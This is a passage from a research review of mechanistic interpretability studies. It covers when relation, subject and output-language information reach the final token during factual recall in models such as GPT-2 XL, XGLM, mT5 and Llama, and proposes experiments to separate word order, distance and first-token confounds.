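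In XGLM and EuroLLM, the combined evidence from knockout and patching suggests that relation information transfers to the final token early, and that this transfer is decisive before the subject's. However, neither method shows that the relation transfer has finished by the time the subject's becomes decisive.

### When the output language arrives

The three-step account leaves out the choice of output language because that choice does not arise in English-only studies. Fierro and colleagues add it as a separate part of the request. They describe the last position's state as a function vector, a representation of a task that the model can apply to different inputs. In XGLM and EuroLLM, this vector first specifies what to extract ("capital of") and later the language of the answer. The model then applies the vector to the subject.

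The output may be in English because the donor's state specified English, or because the state contained no language information and the model defaulted to English. These experiments cannot distinguish the two explanations because all the cross-language donors were English. The conclusion about timing holds either way, because if most of the information that the answer should be in Spanish had not yet reached the last position, the later layers would have supplied it after the swap and the output would have been in Spanish.

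Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, used the same kind of swap to study word translation in Llama 2 7B. Each prompt contained five examples of translated words before the word to translate. In one experiment, the donor asked for a German word in Italian and the recipient asked for a French word in Chinese. With donor "book" and recipient "lemon", the typical outputs were:

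- "lemon" in Chinese after a patch in layers 0 to 11;
- "lemon" in Italian after a patch in layers 12 to 16;
- "book" in Italian after a patch in higher layers.

The output language therefore became decisive before the concept did. Dumas and colleagues describe this as the opposite of the order Fierro and colleagues found, but the two groups disagree mostly about what counts as the concept. In both studies, the model determines the output language before it takes the content of the answer from the input word or subject. Factual recall also has a relation, which comes before the language. In translation, the target language is most of the instruction, and Fierro and colleagues give a similar explanation for the difference.

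But even in translation, the task and the target language may be partly separate. *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors* (Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues, 2026) extracted function vectors from translation prompts in three decoder-only models. A vector from prompts that translate English into one language also improved the ranks of correct translations into other languages. These vectors seem to represent a general instruction to translate, so the target language could arrive separately.

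A more serious conflict concerns whether the language comes before or after the answer. *Lost in Multilinguality* (Wang, Adel and colleagues, 2025) examined LLaMA2-7B and BLOOM-560M with questions in up to 12 languages, all ending in a phrase equivalent to "The answer is:". It compared the last position's states across languages for pairs of questions that shared a fact, shared only the relation, or had different relations. Around layer 9, states for different relations became much less similar, while those for the same relation remained close. States for different answers began to diverge at layer 12 in LLaMA2 and layer 15 in BLOOM. States for the same fact in different languages diverged only at layer 28 in LLaMA2 and layer 19 in BLOOM.

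This gives the order relation, answer, language, whereas patching gives relation, language, answer. The orders probably differ because the methods detect different things. Similarity between states falls when the answer takes a language-specific form, such as "París", instead of a representation shared across languages. Patching detects information about which language to use, which can reach the last position many layers before the model acts on it. That information may also be too small a part of the state to affect the similarity much.

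Llama 2 7B shows both events, but in different tasks. In translation, the output language is decisive from layer 12, while in factual recall the answer begins to take its language-specific form at layer 28. Lu and colleagues similarly found that MLPs in layers 22 to 27 do most of the conversion from English in Llama-3.2-3B. Attention must supply these MLPs with information about the target language, which could arrive in the same layers or much earlier.

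Conversion into the target language can fail even if the model has found the fact. *PolyFact* (2026) reports that in the later layers of a base model, the correct answer ranks highly in English but stays poorly ranked in the target language. A late or missing answer in the target language is therefore not evidence that relation information arrived late.

### Why mT5 might be different

In mT5, the relation becomes decisive in about layers 15 to 21 of the decoder, and the language arrives around layers 15 to 19. Swaps that changed both the relation and the language rarely produced output that reflected only one of the changes, as one would expect if the two arrive together. In every row of the table, such output more often reflected the change of language. The percentages are small, but they don't support the order found in the other two models, where the relation arrives before the language.

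Fierro and colleagues attribute this to cross-attention. In a decoder-only model, the representations of the prompt's tokens change from layer to layer, so the model can learn to move each kind of information to the last position at the layer where it is most prominent. In mT5, every decoder layer attends to the same final encoder output, so extracting the relation and the language at different layers has no advantage.

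This explanation fits the idea that the order in GPT-2 XL reflects when the relation and subject are ready. The mT5 encoder removes differences in readiness, and the relation and output language then reach the last position together. The subject is also ready from the first decoder layer, but it reaches the last position only after layer 15, and extraction events peak later, in layers 19 and 22. Readiness cannot explain this delay. The decoder might need the request before it can use the subject, or its lower layers might serve other purposes.

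The encoder also makes it harder to tell what information the last position is using. Because the encoder's attention works in both directions, "France" and "capital" can each carry information about both the subject and the relation, whichever word comes first. Blocking the decoder's access to "capital" may therefore leave the relation available through "France". Two kinds of information could also arrive together because the encoder has combined them at one token. Fierro and colleagues leave open whether relation and language are entangled in mT5, and call for a closer analysis of what the decoder attends to when each arrives.

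mT5 also differs from the other models in size, training task and training data. A comparison with one encoder-decoder model cannot show that cross-attention is responsible. Training an encoder-decoder and a decoder-only model on the same data would be a better test.

### Model size and Llama

Fierro and colleagues name three gaps in their study: model size, instruction tuning, and models such as Llama that handle several languages despite less multilingual training. They test each of their three model families in only one size, so the difference between XGLM and EuroLLM could come from size, depth, training data or other features. They consider 500 to 1,000 examples per language sufficient, but some comparisons have far fewer. The pairs with different languages and relations include only 35 for Ukrainian in XGLM and 105 for Vietnamese in EuroLLM.

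Agarwal provides some of the missing Llama evidence through similar swaps between prompts that differ in only the relation or only the subject. Agarwal defines the onset as the first of two consecutive tested layers at which the donor's relation or subject determines the output in more than 40 percent of cases. The study tested every other layer and repeated the analysis with different thresholds.

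| Model | Layers | Relation onset, 40% threshold | Relation onset, 50% threshold | Subject onset, either threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 6 | 14 | 18 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 10 | 14 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 16 | 22 | 32 |
| Phi-2 | 32 | 14 | 18 | 24 |

The relation comes first in every model, but the gap depends strongly on the threshold. In Llama-3.2-3B, changing the threshold shrinks the gap from twelve layers to four. The relation's influence must therefore rise slowly or at different layers for different prompts, while the subject's influence rises more steeply.

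This helps reconcile the swaps with Lu and colleagues' knockouts on the same model, in which both the relation and the subject mattered in layers 10 to 20. If the relation becomes decisive for many prompts by layer 6, but for more than half only by layer 14, a substantial part of its transfer would still take place in that range. The subject's onset at layer 18 is also in that range, and its transfer may have begun several layers earlier. However, the swaps and knockouts used different prompts. Only two of Agarwal's eight families, the capitals and languages of countries, concern facts about places, and most of the others ask for grammatical forms or related words.

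Agarwal's experiment does not vary the output language, and the translation experiments on Llama 2 have no relation separate from the translation task, so neither shows whether a Llama model receives the relation and the output language in separate stages, as XGLM and EuroLLM do. Swapping states between English and Spanish prompts with different questions about the same subject would test this directly.

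## How wording and word order change the result

The relation may take effect early because of its role in the answer, or only because of where its words appear in the prompt. Reversing the word order does not settle this by itself, because it also changes several other things. The table below counts the possessive ending as a separate token.

| | "France's capital is" | "The capital of France is" |
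|---|---|---|
| First token | "France", the subject | "The", outside the subject |
| Steps from "France" to the last position | 3 | 1 |
| Steps from "capital" to the last position | 1 | 3 |
| Attention between the two words | "capital" can attend to "France" | "France" can attend to "capital" |

If the order of arrival depended only on distance to the final token, the relation would arrive first in "France's capital is" and the subject would arrive first in "The capital of France is". If it depended on role, the relation would arrive first in both.

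### Both word orders in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J

Geva and colleagues repeated the knockout separately on prompts that begin with the subject and prompts in which it comes later. In both groups, subject information passed to the last position in the same range of layers. This is good evidence that distance does not explain the subject's late arrival. In "The capital of France is", an attention head that attends to the previous token could copy information about "France" to the last position in the lowest layer, yet in such prompts the subject still matters most in the middle and upper layers.

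The relation's curve did change when relation words came before the subject. Blocking the non-subject positions lowered the probability more, and the effect was spread more widely across the layers. Geva and colleagues suspected that the prompt's first token was responsible. They report that relation information still reaches the final token before subject information in both word orders, but the wider spread makes it hard to tell when the relation information arrives.

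### The first token as a confound

In GPT-like models, the probability of the answer usually falls substantially when the last position cannot attend to the first token, whatever that token is. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) helps explain why. Later tokens attend heavily to the first token, but its value vector, which determines what a head copies from it, is unusually small. The first token therefore works like a bias, because a head can place most of its attention there and add little to the residual stream.

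Blocking the first token forces that weight onto other tokens. The following weights are invented:

| Blocked | First token | Relation words | Subject | Last position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| relation words | 0.78 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| relation words and first token | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the bottom row, the head copies five times as much as usual from the subject and the last position. This could disrupt the prediction even if the head's output had nothing to do with the relation.

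The first token usually can't carry the relation, because the causal mask stops attention from bringing it information from other tokens (*Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, 2025). The vector at "The" is therefore the same at every layer in "The capital of France is" and "The currency of France is", so blocking it can't remove information about whether the prompt asks for the capital or the currency.

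Word order determines which knockout includes the first token. Blocking the subject also blocks the first token if the prompt begins with the subject, whereas blocking the non-subject positions does if the prompt begins with "The capital of". The relation's effect could therefore look larger and more spread out in relation-first prompts even if the relation moved the same way in both word orders.

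To check this, Geva and colleagues repeated the main experiment but always let the last position attend to the first token.

| Effect on the answer's probability | First token blocked with its group | First token left open |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking the subject, largest drop | 60% | 40% |
| Blocking non-subject positions, GPT-J layers 5–20 | about 20% | under 5% |

Both models still had clear peaks for the subject and the non-subject positions, at different layers. In GPT-J, little of the relation's effect remains in layers 5 to 20, so its peak must now lie mostly below layer 5. The relation stage is weaker than it appears in the original curve, but more clearly early. The control strengthens the case for peak order and removes much of the overlap that counted against strict order in GPT-J. An effect of just under 5 percent could still reflect some transfer, so the control doesn't establish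 strict order.

Prompts that begin with a one-token subject might also contribute to the subject's smaller effect, but probably not much. In these prompts, leaving the first token open to attention leaves the whole subject open. No prompt had an extraction event when the last position could attend only to the first token, compared with 23.5 percent in GPT-2 XL when it could attend only to the subject's last token. Prompts with one-token subjects at the start must therefore be rare, or the model cannot extract much from those subjects.

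There is another reason to think the early relation peak in GPT-2 XL is real. An informal causal-tracing study with about 40 short prompts also measured where the last position attends. Attention was spread fairly evenly in roughly the first eight layers, and the first token began to dominate only after that. Blocking attention to the first token should therefore cause the least distortion in the layers where the relation has its effect.

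### How much distance still matters

The first token can distort the curve of whichever group contains it, so each word order gives one reliable curve. This is the relation's curve (the non-subject group) when the prompt begins with the subject, and the subject's curve when it begins with relation words. These two curves support the view that relation information reaches the final token early and subject information reaches it late.

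However, these results come from prompts in which the relevant words are relatively close to the last position. This makes the result for the subject more convincing, because the subject's information arrives late even from nearby. It remains open whether relation words would also take effect early from farther away.

The first-token control does not fully answer this, because it averages over both word orders. If a third of the prompts began with relation words, an overall drop of under 5 percent would still allow a drop of almost 15 percent in that third. Repeating the control on the relation-first prompts alone would be a simple way to find out.

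Wang and colleagues' patching experiments on Mistral avoid the problem of the first token. In these experiments, the relation still led when the subject came after it, but by less. Distance, or the subject's ability to attend to the relation words, may therefore explain some of the lead but not all of it.

### The first token in Llama

In Llama, the start-of-text marker normally receives the extra attention. With the marker in place, "France's capital is" and "The capital of France is" have the same first token. Word order therefore no longer changes which group contains the first token, as long as the knockout doesn't block attention to the marker.

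Removing the marker would be a poor way to avoid the confound. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) found that a model trained with the marker always in first place stops concentrating attention on the first token when the marker is missing, and performs much worse. A model trained without a marker concentrates attention on whatever token comes first, though slightly less strongly. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) concludes that at least one mechanism behind the effect does not depend on the marker's embedding. Knockout experiments on an unfamiliar model should therefore treat the first token as a separate group, whether or not the model uses a marker.

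### Other languages and few-shot prompts

Lu and colleagues also projected the last position onto the vocabulary for Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish prompts in Llama-3.2-3B. English relation words ranked first at similar layers as with English prompts, but less often. At layer 16, the rate was 32.65 percent for these languages combined, against 43.3 percent for English.

Lu and colleagues' comparison of languages also compares word orders, although they did not design it to. All the Chinese, Japanese and Korean templates begin with the subject, as in the Chinese equivalent of "Canada's official language is". Most of the English, French and Spanish templates put a relation word before the subject. The similar layers across languages are therefore modest evidence that the timing does not depend on word order, but the average for the non-English prompts mixes both orders.

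The lower rate is harder to explain. Before any intervention, the correct English answer appeared as an intermediate result for 12 to 19 percent of the Chinese, Japanese and Korean test prompts, compared with 46 percent for Spanish, 54 percent for French and 56 percent for English. Chinese, Japanese and Korean differ from the other three languages in both word order and script, and probably in the amount of training data. Comparing possessive prompts with "of" prompts in English would separate word order from the other differences.

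The measure may also favour English, because it counts only close equivalents of the English relation word. If the model represented the relation at the last position in a form closer to Chinese, the measure could miss it.

With five worked examples before the non-English question, relation words ranked first more often, at a rate closer to the English one. Correct English answers also appeared more often. The examples might help the model recognize that it has to recall a fact, but they can also provide information about the relation, in which case not all of the increase comes from the relation words in the final question.

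A further experiment supports the first explanation, at least in part. Lu and colleagues averaged the last position's state over five-shot prompts from all ten relations and several languages, then added twice this average to the last position at layer 3 of prompts without examples. The relation word ranked first even more often than with five examples. The added vector was the same for every relation, so it could not indicate whether the question was about a religion or a currency. It must have helped the model use the relation information in the prompt, or made that information easier to read with vocabulary projection.

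Few-shot prompting therefore changes how strongly the relation appears at the last position, but there is little sign that it changes the layer where the relation appears. There could still be a small shift that doesn't show up in the percentage of prompts where a relation word ranks first, since the relation may arrive at an earlier layer without ranking first any earlier.

### Recited phrases and recalled facts

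The layer at which other information arrives depends much more on the type of prompt. The informal study of GPT-2 XL used causal tracing, with noise on one token per prompt, to compare phrases the model can recite with facts it has to recall. The transfer happens at the layer where restoring the noised token stops helping and restoring the last position starts to help.

| Prompt type | Example | Main transfer, of 48 layers |
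|---|---|---|
| recited strings | ".co." followed by "uk" | about 7–13 |
| recited English phrases | "From Wikipedia, the free" followed by "encyclopedia" | about 15–22 |
| recalled facts | "The capital city of Wales is called" followed by "Cardiff" | about 25–35 |

Overall, the transfer was centred around layers 10 to 15 for recited phrases and around layer 30 for facts. This fits the idea that information moves when it is ready, because the model needs little processing to get from "free" to "encyclopedia" but must first retrieve facts about Wales. The study did not corrupt the relation words separately, so it shows how the timing of subject information can vary, but not whether relation information arrives first.

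The layer ranges are rough because they come from only about 40 prompts, all written by hand. The factual prompts tended to have more tokens between the noised word and the last position, and the model was less confident in its answers to them. A few checks suggested that distance had little or no effect, but the effect of confidence was harder to separate from that of prompt type. The noise was about five times as strong as in the original causal tracing. Results looked the same with somewhat weaker or stronger noise, but much weaker noise changed the averages for some prompt types.

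If GPT-2 XL recited many CounterFact prompts as memorized phrases, their early transfers would shift the average subject curve towards the relation curve. Keeping only correct answers would not remove these prompts. Saynova and colleagues estimate that about 478 of the 1,209 GPT-2 XL prompts involve exact recall of a fact, but a model can recall a fact exactly without having memorized the sentence. Recitation is probably uncommon in this collection, since GPT-2 XL seems to recite only very common phrases reliably.

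### Questions, chat prompts and paraphrases

A final preposition such as "by" gives a cue about the relation, which phrasing the prompt as a question can remove. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2025), which studies facts that models learned in finetuning, used a question-and-answer format to test whether retrieval happens at the last position or specifically at such a preposition. The last token was neither a relation word nor a connected preposition, and the model still retrieved the answer at the last position. Variengien and Winsor's patching experiments, which also used questions followed by "Answer:", go further and show that the relation takes effect before the subject.

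The best evidence for chat prompts comes from *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, in which chat models fill in the blanks in ordinary sentences that follow no fixed template. A simple classifier trained on the outputs of individual attention heads at the position just before the answer identified the correct relation out of five in about 90 to 91 percent of cases. This result held across four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, three Llama and one Qwen. A classifier that used only what the heads copied from the last token of the first-mentioned entity, here the subject, reached about 65 percent.

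Relation information thus reaches the last position even without a fixed template, but these classifiers do not show when it arrives because they combine heads from different layers. Agarwal did measure the order in newer models, but lists natural-language questions and longer contexts as untested.

Paraphrases can change a model's answers a great deal. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) gave 31 models a statement that conflicted with a fact they knew, then asked about the fact in five different ways. In GPT-2 models, the share of answers from memory varied by 7 to 16 percentage points between phrasings. One 14-billion-parameter model answered from memory 0 percent of the time in a standard question format, but 95 percent of the time when the phrasing used "of course". These tests measured only behaviour, so they cannot show whether rewording changes the layer at which the relation or the subject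 arrives, but they give reason not to assume that small changes in wording are harmless.

Researchers disagree about how much the mechanism changes. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) studied subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small and found little overlap between the circuits (sets of important connections) for different templates. But in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), rewording an instruction to Qwen2.5-7B changed the circuit about as much as using different data. On one task, the circuits for the original and reworded prompts shared 74.9 percent of their connections, against 65 to 70 percent for two halves of the same dataset. *Query Circuits* (2025) compared 500-connection circuits for one query and its paraphrases, and found that all of them shared 66 connections.

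The tasks and methods differ too much to say which result would apply to factual recall. Even a complete change of circuit would not necessarily change whether the relation reaches the final token before the attribute is extracted, because different heads could move the relation in the same low layers. But it would make a comparison between only two sentences unreliable.

### A crossed design

Researchers could separate the effects of word order, distance and the first token by varying each one while keeping the fact the same. In the four prompts below, "So" is in the first position and "right now" adds two tokens before the last position.

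| Prompt | Word order | Steps from relation word | Steps from subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| So France's capital is | subject first | 1 | 3 |
| So the capital of France is | relation first | 3 | 1 |
| So France's capital right now is | subject first | 3 | 5 |
| So the capital of France right now is | relation first | 5 | 3 |

Comparing "So France's capital is" with "So France's capital right now is" tests whether relation information reaches the final token later when the relation word is farther away and the word order stays the same. Comparing "So France's capital right now is" with "So the capital of France is" tests the effect of word order, with the relation word three tokens before the final token in both. Comparing "So France's capital is" with "So the capital of France right now is" does the same for the subject, which is also three tokens before the final token in both.

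Removing "So" from each prompt gives four more prompts that start with "France" or "The" but keep the same distances. In GPT-2 and GPT-J, this would directly measure the effect of the first token. In Llama, the start-of-text marker should remain in place and open, so removing "So" should make much less difference.

If the relation arrives early because of its role, its peak should come before the subject's in all eight prompts. If distance determines the order, the subject should peak first in every prompt where it is closer to the last position. The result could also be mixed, with the relation always peaking first but by a smaller margin when its words are farther from the last position.

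The knockouts would need separate groups for the subject, the relation word, the first token and the remaining words. "Right now" needs its own test because its tokens can collect information from both "France" and "capital" and pass it on. Word order also determines whether the relation word can attend to the subject or the subject can attend to the relation word. Further runs that block attention between the two would show whether a difference between the orders depends on that attention.

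The experiment should include several phrasings of each type and many relations, and use only facts that the model completes correctly in all versions. The prompts could be prepared as in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026), which mechanically converted 1,518 fill-in-the-blank prompts into three forms with the same description, relation and answer, and left out 882 others whose wording did not fit the conversion. Requiring a correct answer in every version would favour well-known facts, but it would rule out differences in timing caused by comparing different facts.

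## Subject information that travels through the relation words

In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the relation words come after the subject, so "plays", "the" and "sport" can attend to "Jordan". If "sport" copies something about Jordan and "of" later attends to "sport", subject information reaches the last position indirectly. Most knockout studies would count this subject information as relation information. Geva et al., Endy et al. and Lu et al. measured the order by blocking only attention from the last position, so "sport" could still copy information from "Jordan".

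### Two routes in one prompt

Suppose that "of" receives nine units of evidence for "basketball". Four come directly from "Jordan". Three come from "sport" and would be the same for any athlete. The other two are facts about Jordan that "sport" has picked up from the name. If the contributions simply add up, blocking attention in all layers gives these results:

| Blocked attention | Units lost | What the loss contains |
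|---|---|---|
| from "of" to the subject | 4 | direct subject information |
| from "of" to the other relation words | 5 | relation information (3) and indirect subject information (2) |
| from the other relation words to the subject | 2 | indirect subject information |

The usual experiment consists of the first two rows, which make the relation look slightly more important than the subject. But the subject supplies six of the nine units, and the third row shows the mistake.

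The indirect route also affects the apparent timing. "Sport" can pass on facts about Jordan only after the model has built them up at "Jordan" and copied them across, so this subject information reaches "of" fairly late and appears as a late part of the relation curve. Such a late effect, like those of the non-subject positions in XGLM and EuroLLM, could count against strict order even if all the relation information had arrived long before. Early relation effects are less doubtful, because in the lowest layers the name's vector contains few facts to pass on. Leakage through the relation words therefore weakens the evidence on strict order more than the evidence on peak order.

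In GPT-2 XL, the indirect route through the relation words probably contributes little to extraction. Most extractions still succeeded when Geva and colleagues replaced the non-subject words' vectors with their layer-1 vectors in the input to later attention layers. Layer-1 vectors of these words can hold hardly any facts about the subject. The route could still make the answer more probable without producing an extraction event.

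One of Lu and colleagues' prompts for Llama-3.2-3B is "The official currency of Brazil is called the". The marked relation word, "currency", comes before "Brazil" and cannot attend to it, so blocking attention to "currency" removes no information about Brazil. Most of the English templates share this order, so subject information carried by the relation words is unlikely to explain the whole relation effect in layers 10 to 20. The non-English prompts, many of which begin with the subject, showed drops in the same range of layers.

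### Cutting the relation words off from the subject

*Summing Up the Facts* includes a knockout like the one in the third row. The main model is Pythia-2.8b, and the full dataset has 106 handwritten prompts for ten relations. Each prompt begins with "Fact:", so the subject never comes first.

The researchers measured what individual attention heads copy to the last position from each group of tokens. A head's output is a sum over the positions it attends to, so they could convert each position's part into scores for the vocabulary separately. Leaving out normalization, the part from position c is:

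scores from c = E · [A(T,c) · x_c · W_VO]

T is the last position, and E is the output matrix. The relation words are the same in the prompts for Jordan and the baseball player Mike Trout, so if the part from those words favours "basketball" for Jordan and "baseball" for Trout, their positions probably contain information about the subject.

Subject information travelled through the relation words in head 15 of layer 22 (L22H15), which specializes in sports and communication. Through this head, the relation words raised the score of basketball more than any other sport for Jordan, baseball for Trout and football for the American football player Tom Brady. For Jordan, the relation words added 1.03 to the score of "basketball", while the subject added only 0.40. Much of the 1.03 is a general increase for sport-related words, since "games" received even more, but some of it must depend on who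 the player is.

The researchers then blocked attention to the subject from every relation word except the last, "of". The table shows how the correct sport ranked in what each head copied from the relation words, before and after the knockout. Rank 0 is the top, so a higher number after the knockout means the head promotes the correct sport less.

| Head | Michael Jordan | Mike Trout | Tom Brady |
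|---|---|---|---|
| L22H15 | 1 → 0 | 1 → 3 | 0 → 9 |
| L17H30 | 43 → 52 | 55 → 139 | 31 → 37 |
| L18H25 | 58 → 60 | 129 → 84 | 102 → 93 |

For Trout, the answer fell 84 places in one head and two in another, but rose 45 in the third. For Jordan, it fell slightly in two heads and rose to the top in L22H15.

The study reports only 18 combinations of head and prompt, from six heads, three athletes and three landmarks. After the knockout, the answer's rank fell in eleven, rose in three and stayed the same in four. The average fall of 167 places is misleading because one case accounts for nearly all of it. Head L26H8 already ranked "India" around 22,600th for the Taj Mahal before the knockout, so it was not contributing the answer. Without this case the average fall is 9 places, and the median for all 18 is 2. The knockout had a large effect in a few cases, such as the Colosseum in head L21H23,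 where "Italy" fell from rank 0 to 77. This is evidence that the indirect route exists in Pythia-2.8b. It doesn't show how much the final answer depends on that route, because a rank within one head doesn't measure the size of that head's contribution.

The study's relation group also includes "of", the last position. During the knockout, "of" could still attend to the subject, and a higher head could then read subject information from "of". Any subject information that remained in the relation group may therefore have come directly from the subject to "of".

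The effect seems clearer in Pythia-6.9B. Head L26H6 of that model attends to the relation words and not to the name, yet it favours "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham. When the researchers blocked all attention from the relation words to the subject, the head favoured the same set of sports for every player. They suggest that a head in a lower layer moves facts about the player to the word "sport", where L26H6 reads them. But the study counts "of" as a relation word, so this knockout also stops "of" from attending to the subject. The result shows that L26H6 depends on subject information stored at the relation words, which could be at "sport" or at "of".

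The relation heads of Pythia-2.8b mostly lacked this sensitivity to the subject. The researchers expect larger models to use more sophisticated circuits, but a result for one head in one larger model, reported without figures, only weakly supports a trend with size.

### An answer that forms at the relation word

Prompts avoid the ambiguity about "of" when another token follows the relation word. *Back Attention* (Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou, 2025) uses prompts such as "Mozart's mother is", which should lead to "Maria". Here the relation word is "mother", and the last position is "is". The paper analyzes 889 such prompts in Llama2-7B, which has 32 layers. The prompts cover 26 types of fact, but include only facts that the model could also use in a two-step question, so they may favour well-known people and places.

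Their method, logit flow, splits each attention and MLP update into many small components, which they call neurons. It scores a component v by how much it raises the log probability of the answer s when added to the layer's input h:

Imp(v) = log p(s | h + v) − log p(s | h)

Both probabilities come from vocabulary projection. Each attention component copies from one position, so its score shows which position and layer the support for the answer comes from. Components in low layers rarely raise the answer's probability directly. To find the important ones, the researchers measured how strongly each MLP component activates the 300 most important attention components.

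Support for "Maria" came from lower layers at the subject ("Mozart") and from higher layers at the relation word ("mother") and the last position ("is"). At all three positions, the important MLP components were generally just below the attention components they activated. Yu and colleagues conclude that enrichment and extraction take place twice. At "Mozart", the model assembles facts about Mozart, including the names of both his parents. At "mother" and "is", higher layers combine these facts with the relation and extract his mother's name.

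To check this, they compared the scores of the right answer and a conflicting one, such as "Maria" and "Leopold", at each position. The vector at "Mozart" is the same whichever parent the prompt asks about, so it cannot favour the right one. At the relation word and the last position, the difference between the scores began to grow around layers 19 and 20. In those layers, then, the vector at "mother" begins to favour the right answer as well as representing the relation.

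The subject contributes in lower layers than the relation word does, but this is weak evidence against peak order because logit flow could easily miss an early transfer of relation information. It mostly detects components that favour the answer itself or help to activate components that do. If an early layer passes on to the last position only that the prompt asks for a mother, this does little to favour "Maria" directly. The late contribution from "mother" already combines subject and relation. A knockout of the relation word in the same upper layers would remove this contribution and show a late "relation" effect.

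Two-step questions provide further evidence. In "Mozart's mother's spouse is", the vector at "mother" is the same as in the shorter prompt, so its upper layers still favour "Maria", although the right answer is now "Leopold". Yu and colleagues tested 568 such questions about chains of three people. Llama2-7B gave the right answer in 52.3 percent of cases and the intermediate person in 42.4 percent. In the remaining 5.3 percent, it applied the second relation to the first person, for example by naming Mozart's own wife. The first relation word had much more influence when the model named the intermediate person. Llama3.1-8B and Llama3.2-3B showed a similar trend.

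We would expect these errors if the relation word passes on an answer it has already helped to form. They don't prove it, because the last position could also combine "Mozart" and "mother" by itself. The size of the relation word's role is uncertain too. Activation patching also picked out the subject, relation and last positions, but the effect was weaker at the relation position.

In principle, a relation token could select the requested answer by itself. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) contains a proof in which a hand-built network does this. The first layer gives the relation token all the subject's answers, each in its own slot. Each later layer checks one binary digit of the requested relation's number and clears the slots that don't match. With eight relations, the eight answers are reduced to four, then two, then one. All the subject's answers are present before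 the relation selects among them, which is the reverse of the three-step account. The proof does not show how trained models work, but it means that the transformer design does not itself require relation information to reach the final token first.

### When the last relation word is also the last position

*Relation Also Knows* reports that knowledge related to the relation gathers at the last relation token until the middle-late layers. This sounds like Yu and colleagues' result for "mother", but it concerns a different kind of token:

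| Study | Example prompt | Last relation token | Last position |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Summing Up the Facts* | Fact: Mike Trout plays the sport of | of | of |
| Yu and colleagues | Mozart's mother is | mother | is |
| *Relation Also Knows* | Marco Reus is a citizen of | of | of |

In *Relation Also Knows* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), the last relation token is also the last input token. Even in "The mother tongue language of Isabelle Breitman is", the paper counts "is" as the last relation token and treats the words before the name as a prefix. Its result therefore describes what happens after relation information has reached the last position, not what information collects at a word such as "citizen".

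Liu and colleagues first used causal tracing with noise on the relation words. Restoring attention or MLP outputs at the last token recovered an average of 2.23 percentage points of the answer's probability in GPT-2 XL and 3.15 in GPT-J, compared with at most 0.06 at any other position. In Llama-2 7B, it recovered only 0.06 points, compared with 0.02 or less elsewhere. They conclude that the hidden state at the last relation token is all that matters for the relation. But the other words could still be important despite their low figures. Restoring an output at "citizen" left the noise at "of" and the other relation words, and the model may need several of them intact.

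These prompts, unlike the question-and-answer prompts in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, cannot separate the effect of a token being a relation word from the effect of it being last.

Liu and colleagues then used vocabulary projection to examine the last position. For each relation, they collected 200 possible answers, such as languages for "is a native speaker of", and counted how many of the top 50 tokens were on the list. In GPT-2 XL, this number rose from the first layer to layer 36 of 48 and then levelled off. Removing the MLP updates at the last position reduced the number much more than removing the attention updates did.

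Relation information can therefore arrive early without being fully processed. "Native speaker" may reach "of" in a low layer, but the MLPs at that position appear to keep turning it into candidate languages until three quarters of the way up the network. By then, subject information has been arriving for many layers. Strict order can still hold, because it concerns when relation information is transferred, not when it is processed. But if the relation steers extraction, the first heads to extract the attribute may have to use a relation representation that the model has not finished processing.

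However, subject information can also raise the share, so the rise does not measure the relation alone. For "Hersekzade Ahmed Pasha is affiliated with the religion", the top ten tokens at layer 37 include "Islam", "Islamic" and "Ahmad". The name has probably influenced this list, and "Islam" is one of the answers counted in the share.

Liu and colleagues go further and conclude that the model extracts the answer from the candidates gathered for the relation. Their evidence is that the share and the rank of the correct answer improve together, with a rank correlation of 0.97 across the layers of GPT-2 XL and 0.73 for GPT-J. But two quantities that both rise through the layers will correlate strongly even if neither depends on the other. And the answer was among the candidates for only 68 percent of the GPT-2 XL prompts.

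Liu and colleagues' editing experiment gives a better idea of how much the last position's state depends on the relation. They changed facts by modifying the MLP at layer 36 of GPT-2 XL, using its input at the last position. Without any protection for other subjects, the edited model still favoured the original answer in only 35.1 percent of tests on other subjects with the same relation, compared with 78.6 percent before editing. Adding a constraint to protect other subjects raised this to 68.6 percent. The MLP's input must therefore be similar for different subjects with the same relation. Liu and colleagues infer that it contains little subject information, but a small part of a vector can still determine which answer the model gives.

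### Blocking both routes at once

Recent work on dates suggests a way to separate direct and indirect routes. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, studied prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", where the right answer depends on the year. They treated the relation word, "played", separately from the last token, "for", and stopped the subject, the relation words and the last position, one at a time, from attending to the year.

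In all four models, which have 7 to 8 billion parameters and include Llama-3.1-8B, information about the year travelled by two main routes. Blocking the subject's attention to the year lowered the answer's probability in early to middle layers, and blocking the last position's attention to the year lowered it from the middle layers upwards. Niwa and colleagues find that the contributions of these routes add up and that most prompts use both. Blocking the relation words' attention to the year had only a small effect, but this doesn't show whether the relation words carry information about Ronaldo.

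The same approach would work for the subject. In the runs below, "middle words" are all the tokens between the subject and the last position. The group has to include words such as "the", because any middle word could pass on subject information.

| Run | Last position to subject | Middle words to subject | Last position to middle words |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | open | open | open |
| B | blocked | open | open |
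| C | open | blocked | open |
| D | blocked | blocked | open |
| E | open | open | blocked |
| F | open | blocked | blocked |

Each letter stands for the answer's logit in that run. A − B is the effect of blocking the direct route, A − C is the effect of blocking the indirect route, and A − D is the effect of blocking both. If A − D is larger than the sum of the other two differences, the routes can partly replace each other, and a standard knockout of the subject understates how much the model relies on the subject.

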